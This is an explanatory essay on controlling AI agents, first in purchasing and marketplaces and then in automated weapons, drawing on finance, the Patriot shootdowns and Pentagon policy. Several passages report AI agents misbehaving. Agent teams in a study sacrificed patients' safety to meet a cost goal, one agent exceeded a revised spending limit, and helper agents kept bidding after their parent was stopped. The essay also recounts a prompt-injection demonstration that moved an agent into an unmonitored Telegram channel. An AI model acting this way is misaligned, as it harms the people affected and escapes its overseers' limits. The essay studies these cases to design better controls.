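Agents already do some purchasing. Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers within set limits, though people still negotiate for the suppliers. Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that organisations rarely connected agents to one another deliberately, so the following example is hypothetical.

A company has five factories, each with its own purchasing agent that needs 2,000 units of the same $10 part. A fire has stopped production of the part, and the only supplier is auctioning its last 8,000 units. Each minute, the agent that would miss out raises its bid by 5% and the others match it. The price would be about $21 after 15 minutes, $43 after 30 and $187 after an hour.

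All five agents belong to the same company, so it is bidding against itself. It will get 8,000 parts whatever it pays. The result depends on which hard limit it has set:

| Hard limit | Price when bidding stops | Extra cost of 8,000 parts |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 for each order | $24.07 | $112,500 |
| $15 for each part | $14.77 | $38,200 |
| No agent may outbid another of the company's agents | $10 | $0 |

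The ban on self-bidding serves the same purpose as the self-match check for simulated trading agents, and nobody has to guess a suitable price. To apply the ban, the company must send all its bids through one system that can recognise them as its own. Staff then have to decide which factories will get less than they need.

The software should check an agent's authority at the moment of each purchase. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical buyer that mistakenly authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then corrects the figure to $10,000 during the negotiation. The agent has checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

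The company also needs a kill switch that reaches any helper agents its agents have created. If an agent has delegated the search for parts to three helpers, stopping only the original agent may leave the helpers bidding. Reid and colleagues recommend passing the shutdown signal from each agent to its helpers and giving every helper a time limit in case the signal fails.

### Putting one agent in charge of safety

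Each of the five agents is doing its job, but none is responsible for what the company spends in total. Psychologists call it diffusion of responsibility when members of a group leave a problem to someone else. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens in teams of AI agents.

In one study, either a single agent or a team of nine was asked to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of $1,000 or less per patient.

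The two goals were incompatible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if it sent the other 73 home at $500 each, the average cost would be $1,445. The researchers could therefore see how far the agents sacrificed safety to save money.

Teams generally gave up more of it than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for two weaker models. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others ranged from 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's general ability or its results on a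 different task.

Another AI model read the transcripts of the sepsis task and found that teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it would harm patients, or try to fix it. The table shows how several changes affected the results across the five models, and how much of each improvement these three behaviours could statistically explain.

| Change from the ordinary team | Extra sepsis cases caught, in percentage points | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
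|---|---|---|
| One agent instead of a team | 24 | 84% |
| Group chat | 13 | 74% |
| Safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Safety document and safety lead | 32 | 62% |

The manager made one of the eight programmers the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to change any file. The manager wrote the safety document, which listed the safety requirements, before dividing up the work. The document seems to have made agents more cautious without making them test more. The improvement from group chat was small enough to be due to chance.

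Other changes did not reliably help, including having agents review each other's work, telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety, and requiring programmers to take concerns to the manager. A lead may work better because it has a clear duty to check the whole system and the power to fix it.

The evidence that a lead helps is stronger than the evidence for why it helps. The researchers assigned the lead themselves and compared the results, whereas the explanation relies on a model's reading of transcripts. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. A lead without the document had uneven results. All five models came from Anthropic, where two of the researchers work.

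The company could make one agent responsible for total spending on the scarce part and let it stop the other agents. The company should also name a person to answer for that agent's work, because the risk of a fine or a damaged career gives a manager a reason to be careful but doesn't threaten an agent.

### Several companies on one marketplace

Now suppose the five agents belong to five different companies that buy through the same marketplace. A ban on self-bidding no longer helps, because every rival bid comes from another company. The marketplace operator can still act, because all the bids pass through its system.

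It could pause an auction whenever the price rises by more than 20% within ten minutes. Bidding would stop after four minutes, at $12.16. The supplier could then confirm how many parts it has, and each buyer's staff could decide what the part is worth to them.

The operator could also slow the bidding down. If it allowed one price rise every ten minutes, the price after an hour would be $13.40 instead of $187, unless the agents responded with larger increases. A charge of $1 per bid would make little difference, because the first 5% rise already adds $1,000 to an order for 2,000 parts. Small charges are better suited to stopping large numbers of requests that cost almost nothing to send.

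A pause doesn't increase the supply of parts. If the shortage is real, a higher price may direct the parts to the companies that need them most. The marketplace operator could instead ration them by giving each company 80% of its order, or 1,600 units of a 2,000-unit order. But an agent that expected this would order 2,500 units to get the 2,000 it needs, so the operator should base the rations on past purchases. Competing buyers generally cannot agree on a maximum price, because that could break competition law.

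Voluntary restraint is unlikely to be enough. Reid and colleagues cite a simulation called GovSim, in which language models shared a renewable resource such as a fishery. With neutral instructions, the models usually used it up quickly, even though a sustainable strategy was available. An agent that holds back may leave more for its rivals, so limits have to apply to every agent.

A clearance period would let staff cancel a purchase before it becomes final. But it would also let agents reserve parts from several sellers and cancel most of the orders later, which would make a shortage look worse. A cancellation fee would discourage this.

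Reid and colleagues and Tomašev and colleagues both want to hide some details of these controls from the agents, so that the agents cannot exploit them. Stock exchanges instead publish their thresholds, which risks a magnet effect. If the agents here knew about the pause at $12.16, they might hurry to buy before it.

Each company could digitally sign its agents' records and add them to a shared log, so that it is possible to establish later who drove up the price. A signature makes it hard for the company to deny having supplied a record, though it does not prove that the record is true.

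Consumers' agents could cause similar swings. Suppose thousands of them shop for insurance and one insurer cuts its price slightly. The agents all switch to that insurer, which raises its price to cope with the demand, and then they all leave for the next cheapest. Reid and colleagues suggest a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the switch, which would give insurers time to respond before the next wave of customers arrived.

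### When nobody governs the whole

In the open setting, each of the five companies controls only its own agents, which look for parts through websites, emails and other agents. If one marketplace pauses bidding, the agents can buy elsewhere, as crypto traders could if a single exchange halted trading.

Suppose the five companies have set price limits of $15, $20, $25, $30 and $40. With 8,000 parts available, four companies can get their 2,000, so bidding stops just above $15, when the company with the lowest limit drops out and gets none. If only 2,000 parts are left, bidding stops just above $30. A company's limit caps the price it pays, but how far the price rises also depends on the other companies' limits.

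The demand may be fake. In a Sybil attack, one party runs many agents that pose as unrelated buyers or sellers, so a dishonest supplier could invent rival bidders. Identity binding would make this harder, but nobody can require it of every agent on the internet. A company can still limit its exposure to strangers, for example by paying a new seller no more than $5,000 before the goods arrive.

Agents may also rely on faulty tools from public directories that nobody vets. Reid and colleagues report that research by the UK AI Security Institute found signs of AI authorship in 6% of tool servers of one common type in early 2025 and 62% a year later. If all five agents used the same faulty stock-checking tool, they could start a bidding war over a shortage that didn't exist.

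An agent can move outside a marketplace's safeguards without its company noticing. A seller might tell it to follow a link and finish the deal in a private chat, where the marketplace's pauses and records do not apply. The security company Zenity Labs demonstrated a similar weakness by using hidden instructions to make an agent accept an attacker's messages over Telegram. A company can reduce this risk by letting its agent connect only to services on an approved list.

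### Where the comparison with trading breaks down

A trading firm can measure each order in money, but an AI agent's work is more varied. meelod's essay *Useful Is Not Governable* argues that this variety makes simple limits harder to design. A cap of 100 actions an hour would treat 100 web searches the same as 100 deleted customer records.

Some harms don't show up in any metric while there is still time to act. If an agent wrongly refuses people benefits or screens out good job applicants, no price moves to reveal the mistake. The organisation might count appeals or complaints, but these can take weeks to arrive, and many people never make one.

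Designers can sometimes put a price on the harm an agent causes. Tomašev and colleagues discuss agents that fill a shared database with repetitive text, which makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone. They propose a fee that rises with the similarity between the new text and what the database already holds, so an entry that was 95% redundant would cost a lot to add. Software can measure similarity before it accepts the text, but it has no comparably simple way to measure whether a hiring decision is fair.

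When nobody can measure the harm, a company can restrict the kinds of action an agent takes. meelod distinguishes what a system may propose, prepare, carry out with approval, or never do. A purchasing agent might compare suppliers and draft orders freely, buy ordinary parts within a price limit, need approval for a new supplier, and be unable to sign a five-year contract. Brokers apply a similar check under the Market Access Rule when a customer is not allowed to trade a particular security.

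These permissions need regular review, because people tend to add to them. One employee connects the agent to a database, and another removes the final approval step because it seems slow. Each change makes the agent more useful, but together they may give it powers that nobody would have approved at the start.

meelod's answer to the mismatch is to borrow finance's questions, such as who owns each limit and what happens to actions already under way, without assuming that every system needs a circuit breaker. This is sensible for an agent that does many kinds of work. For an agent whose main danger is losing money, a company can copy the trading control almost directly. The share-trading app Robinhood does this by confining a customer's AI agent to a separate account, according to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026). A customer with $50,000 who puts $2,000 in that account has exposed 4%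 of the money to the agent's mistakes, provided it can't borrow. The customer remains responsible for the trades.

### Could payment networks serve as a common venue?

AI agents have no equivalent of a stock exchange that all their actions must pass through. But many go through a few large companies, which could apply limits and halts to the actions they handle.

Payment networks are the strongest candidates for overseeing agents' purchases. Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026 for some customers of two banks. It lets the merchant, the merchant's bank and the cardholder's bank recognise that an agent made a purchase. They could therefore slow or block agents' payments while people continued to use their cards. Payment data would show the price and the seller, but not, for example, whether a factory needed the part its agent bought. Payment controls would also miss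 harmful actions that involved no payment.

Marketplaces know more about what agents are bidding for and can pause an auction before anyone owes money, but their incentives are less reliable. A marketplace that takes a 5% commission would earn $4,000 from selling the 8,000 parts at $10 each and about $17,300 at $43 each, so it has a reason to let the bidding continue. Stock exchanges also earn money from trading, which is one reason to have a regulator set or approve the rules for halts.

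Cloud providers and AI companies could stop many agents at once, including agents that send emails or edit files. This would help if a faulty model update affected thousands of customers. It would be a crude response to a bidding war, because stopping every agent that used the model could also interrupt a hospital's appointment system. A provider that could identify individual agents could stop only those bidding for the part.

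Some agents run on their owners' own computers, where no cloud provider can monitor them. Chan and colleagues suggest collecting incident reports from the people and agents that interact with such agents, which would help investigators but rarely stop the first mistake. If one of these agents bought parts for a company directly from a supplier and paid by bank transfer, it would also bypass the marketplace and the card network. The company's bank could still block the payment, but by then the agent might already have agreed to the price.

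## What carries over to automated weapons?

Testing, approval, and limits on where, when and what a weapon may attack carry over to automated weapons, and US policy already requires them. A halt that stops both sides does not carry over, because enemies have no common venue that could impose one and each may doubt that the other has stopped. A human operator adds little without the information and training to overrule the machine, as the US Patriot missile system showed when it shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

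The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls a weapon autonomous if a person activates it and it then selects and attacks a specific target by itself. According to *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟*, a report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, the person may know what kind of target the weapon searches for but not whom it will hit or when. A drone that flies itself is not autonomous in this sense if an operator chooses the target and orders the attack.

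### The "flash war" argument

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security think tank, warns that opposing automated weapons could escalate a conflict faster than commanders could intervene, much as trading algorithms drove down prices in 2010. He noted in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields lack the circuit breakers that pause trading on stock markets. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that each side has to go faster to keep up with the other.

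Suppose two countries keep automated patrol boats a few kilometres apart, and each side's software fires two shots ten seconds after every shot from the other side. A sensor fault makes one boat fire once. The other side fires two shots, the first side fires four, and after a minute the two sides have fired 127 shots. The software has worked as intended for every shot except the first. A commander who needs a minute to find out what is happening cannot stop the exchange before then.

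The comparison with trading weakens over long distances. Trading algorithms only exchange messages, but a missile travelling one kilometre a second needs five minutes to cover 300 kilometres, which may be long enough for a phone call. A flash war is more plausible where forces are close together or attack each other's computer networks.

Military institutions may also slow the spread of such weapons, because armed forces have to buy and test them, write procedures and train crews. Data from real combat is scarce, and it goes out of date when an enemy changes tactics. A flash war would require both sides to have automated weapons that are near each other and authorized to fire.

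US plans have weakened this objection. According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to envisage AI that starts actions while people monitor it. The doctrine also says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, though a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a September 2026 plan for a military command for autonomous warfare, as well as Army guidance to speed up the delivery of autonomous combat vehicles and other systems by fiscal year 2028. Plans often slip, but a shortage of data may not delay them much, because armies under pressure could deploy the weapons anyway and accept more mistakes.

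Governments could also treat a clash between unmanned boats as an accident and decline to escalate. In a market, a falling price automatically draws in the next participant, but a clash has no such price. Still, leaders might have only minutes to decide, with poor information about who fired first. No flash war has happened yet, so the argument rests on analogy and on cases in which one side's automated weapon made a mistake.

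### How Patriot shot down a British Tornado

Patriot uses radar to track aircraft and missiles and fires its own missiles to intercept them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, so a human is in the loop. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years as an Army psychologist and officer working with such systems. He writes that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriot operated in much more crowded skies.

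Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, heading for the Patriot battery. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, explains how several weaknesses combined:

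- Patriot's criteria for recognising these missiles covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. They were broad enough to match a descending jet.
- The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had a fault, most likely a power failure, that its crew did not know about.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
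- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the operators had only a limited picture of what else was flying nearby.

The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and did not focus on spotting false alarms. They fired on the Tornado, and both airmen died. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

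The US investigation concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense". In *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US officials attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's faulty equipment. The British inquiry listed that fault as one of eight contributing factors. Its broader explanation is more useful for preventing a repeat, because equipment on other aircraft will also fail.

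### A second check that failed

After the Tornado's loss, commanders had Patriot units put their launchers on standby, according to Hawley. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. The commanders apparently wanted people to take a second look before each shot.

On 2 April, Patriot reported a ballistic missile near Karbala in central Iraq. Hawley says this was a false track caused by electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. While searching for the nonexistent missile, the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

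US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a different account. It found that two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet itself for a missile, according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Each report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch. Hawley's version may explain that order, since a summary could describe "bring your launchers to ready" as an instruction to fire. On either account, the extra people did not provide an independent check, because they relied on similar radar information, and on Hawley's account the officer also did not know, or had forgotten, what his order would make the machine do.

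### Why a rare error mattered so much

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not the 2003 Iraq war. Over 30 days, Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights.

Patriot shot down friendly aircraft on two of those flights, or fewer than 0.01% of them. But it engaged only nine real missiles, so two of its 11 targets, or 18%, were friendly. If it had engaged 900 missiles, the same two mistakes would have been about 0.2% of its targets. A company that tests an automated system mostly on dangerous cases can likewise underestimate false alarms, because even a tiny error rate produces many of them when nearly every case is harmless.

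The board recommended more operator control, better sharing of information between air-defence systems, and repairs to the identification equipment, which had already performed poorly in many training exercises. British commanders recommended checking each aircraft's equipment by radio after take-off and changing the Tornado's cockpit warning to detect every kind of failure.

The strictest change came immediately after the F/A-18 incident, when the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that this was often impractical against ballistic missiles, which leave too little time to ask, but no more of these missiles came. The Army later taught operators to question the system's classifications. In 2017, Hawley wrote that training was still too short and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow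 the script.

People make such mistakes with conventional weapons too. In March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15E jets, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that the suspected shooter was a piloted fighter jet. An automated weapon's performance should therefore be compared with that of people in the same conditions, although one software fault can affect many weapons at once.

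### How weapons differ from trading and consumer products

| | Finance | Product safety | Automated weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Protect investors and keep markets working | Prevent unreasonable injuries | Defeat an enemy without hitting civilians or friendly forces |
| Time horizon | Often minutes for a faulty trading program | Often weeks or months for a repeated fault | About one minute for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado |
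| Accountability | The licensed firm and named managers | The maker | Commanders and operators, under military rules and the law of war |
| Tolerance for recoverable errors | High for many financial losses | High for damaged property, none for deaths | Very low, because errors often kill |

An enemy tries to make a weapon fail. Traders also look for weaknesses in each other's algorithms, but they have to follow the same rules and generally want the exchange to keep running. Exchanges publish the thresholds at which they halt trading, but an army that published its weapons' exact limits would show the enemy how to get around them.

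Stopping an automated weapon can also get people killed. Suppose ignoring a real missile would kill ten soldiers and shooting down a friendly jet would kill two airmen. If only lives count, firing is better than doing nothing whenever the chance that the target is a missile exceeds one in six. Waiting is better than firing or doing nothing if the crew can learn more before the target gets close. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have gained from waiting, but nobody had trained them to use the available minute that way.

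ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a Pentagon memo of 28 September 2026 on defences against drones. Under the memo, commanders should weigh the risk of waiting alongside the risk of using a system, and an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. These rules are reasonable when drones are already attacking a base, but requiring an explanation also makes it more work to refuse a doubtful system.

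### Who answers for a mistaken shot?

Under the law of war, military commanders can be criminally responsible if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing war crimes and failed to act. This rule is hard to apply to an autonomous weapon, because software cannot commit a crime. A commander who deliberately sends an indiscriminate weapon into a town may be guilty of a war crime, but an honest mistake about a target is usually not one.

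The Patriot cases led to little individual punishment. The British inquiry found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had followed the rules for self-defence. Hawley says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F/A-18 case, but Central Command's spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley thought a reprimand would have been unfair, because the crews had done what they were trained to do.

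He blames the Army for trusting the automation too readily and preparing its operators badly. *Machine Failing* (2024) points to earlier causes, citing the Patriot shootings as evidence that flaws in developing and buying software contribute to military accidents. On these accounts, punishing the operator would leave the main causes in place. Armed forces could borrow from Britain's Senior Managers Regime and, before anyone uses a weapon, name the officers responsible for its target criteria, training and updates.

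### Testing and approval

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires realistic testing, including against an enemy that adapts and takes countermeasures. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and a slightly different group of three must approve them again before troops receive them.

A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change enough to fall outside the original approval. Like the FDA's plans for medical devices, this allows some updates without new approvals, but developers still have to test changes. The directive also calls for monitoring to detect when changes in the surroundings require more tests. Patriot needed this kind of review when it moved from the Cold War missions its designers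 had in mind to skies full of friendly aircraft.

The directive exempts some defensive systems from the senior approvals. These are operator-supervised systems that attack objects such as incoming missiles to protect occupied places or vehicles. A Patriot battery defending a base against missiles would probably qualify. The exemption makes sense because missile attacks can overwhelm human operators, but the Patriot shootings happened during this kind of defence. Exempt weapons must still go through testing and the ordinary purchasing process.

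On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that this is the policy's first fixed schedule for revision. The update was due by 3 September, but the department does not appear to have published a new version by early December. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that the update should mainly tighten definitions, because people often confuse weapons that an operator supervises with weapons that act alone.

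### Limits on area, time and target

Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to complete their attacks within the time, area and other limits that commanders and operators intend. If a weapon can't do this, it must break off the attack or get an operator's input before continuing. These requirements are the closest military counterparts to a broker's hard limits.

Suppose an army sends out 20 drones to attack enemy vehicles, and a fault makes them mistake every lorry for a tank. If each drone can attack twice, they could hit 40 civilian lorries. A limit of one attack each would cut this to 20. A shared limit of three attacks, after which a person must check the results, would cut it to three, but the drones would have to communicate to keep count. The enemy may jam their radios, which would disable the shared count and any kill switch that relies on radio. Each drone therefore also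 needs limits that work without a signal, such as a boundary it cannot cross and a time after which it shuts down.

Limits on area work best where there are few civilians. A ten-kilometre square of open sea may contain only warships, while one city block may contain hundreds of people. Limits on targets depend on the weapon recognising the target correctly, which Patriot failed to do.

The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly or have unpredictable effects. One reason, Al Bayan explains, is that a soldier who surrenders becomes protected within seconds, and recognising the surrender may require understanding a gesture in context. For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposes limits on targets, area and duration, plus an effective way to deactivate them.

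### Learning from incidents

Military investigations can be thorough, as the British inquiry into the Tornado was. It ran alongside the US Army's investigations, and the two countries shared evidence. Having both British and US conclusions to compare provides some of the benefit of aviation's independent investigators.

Directive 3000.09 also calls for data collection after a weapon enters service, but outsiders often learn little. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18, and the Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) says the department has revealed little about which weapons have gone through the directive's reviews. Some secrecy is necessary, since describing a flaw could help an enemy exploit it. Legislators or inspectors with security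 clearance could still check whether the armed forces had fixed the flaw.

### Why enemies cannot share a circuit breaker

An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law compares interacting military AI systems with the algorithms of the Flash Crash and suggests borrowing the stock market's circuit breakers. One side in a conflict can impose a similar halt on its own forces. The Air Force's order to Patriot units worked this way because the Air Force had authority over every battery.

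A stock exchange stops all its traders at once, but enemies have to trust each other to stop. Suppose a pause would save one side 100 lives if the enemy also paused, but lead to 400 more deaths on that side if the enemy kept firing. That side could expect a pause to save lives only if it were more than 80% sure that the enemy would pause too.

A side can still limit its own fire in an exchange. If the first country in the patrol-boat example let its boats fire only three shots before a person had to approve more, the exchange would end after nine shots instead of reaching 127. But it would receive six shots and fire only three, and an enemy that knew about the limit could exploit it. The country could reduce this risk by limiting only shots at enemy boats and letting its own boats intercept as many incoming missiles as they can.

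### Hotlines and agreed rules

After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link in 1963. A hotline is too slow to stop an exchange that lasts a minute, but leaders can use it to explain a malfunction before either side orders a larger attack. The explanation helps only if the other side believes it, so records of what the weapon did would be valuable.

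Rules agreed in advance can work faster because each side can build them into its software. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, which could be modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. In that agreement, the two navies promised, among other things, not to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at each other's ships. A modern version could require automated boats to keep a minimum distance and signal that nobody is aboard. In the patrol-boat example, more distance would give both sides more time to recognise a fault.

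Even rival countries can make such agreements if both want to avoid an accidental war. In November 2024, for example, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Sixty countries have endorsed a political declaration on responsible military use of AI. Neither commitment lets one country check another's software, and a government may abandon a voluntary rule once fighting starts.

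### The Geneva decision of November 2026

On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on lethal autonomous weapons, after more than ten years of discussion. They were reviewing the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Government experts have 2027 and 2028 to prepare a text and will recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

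Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries had proposed negotiating a binding agreement to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict others. About 100 countries supported binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, arguing that the existing law of war was enough. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so a few members could block the proposal. Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate", so the experts' mandate in the final text is to "develop" an instrument, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

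The decision did not settle which weapons to ban. Countries may find it difficult even to agree on the scope, since international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress. Compliance would also be hard to check. A software update could allow a drone that had needed an operator's approval to attack by itself, and an inspector could not see the difference from outside.

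The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity. The UN's disarmament chief called it a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. Some observers suggest that countries could negotiate a treaty outside the convention if the need for consensus blocks an agreement within it. Such a treaty would not bind the United States, Russia or Israel unless they joined.
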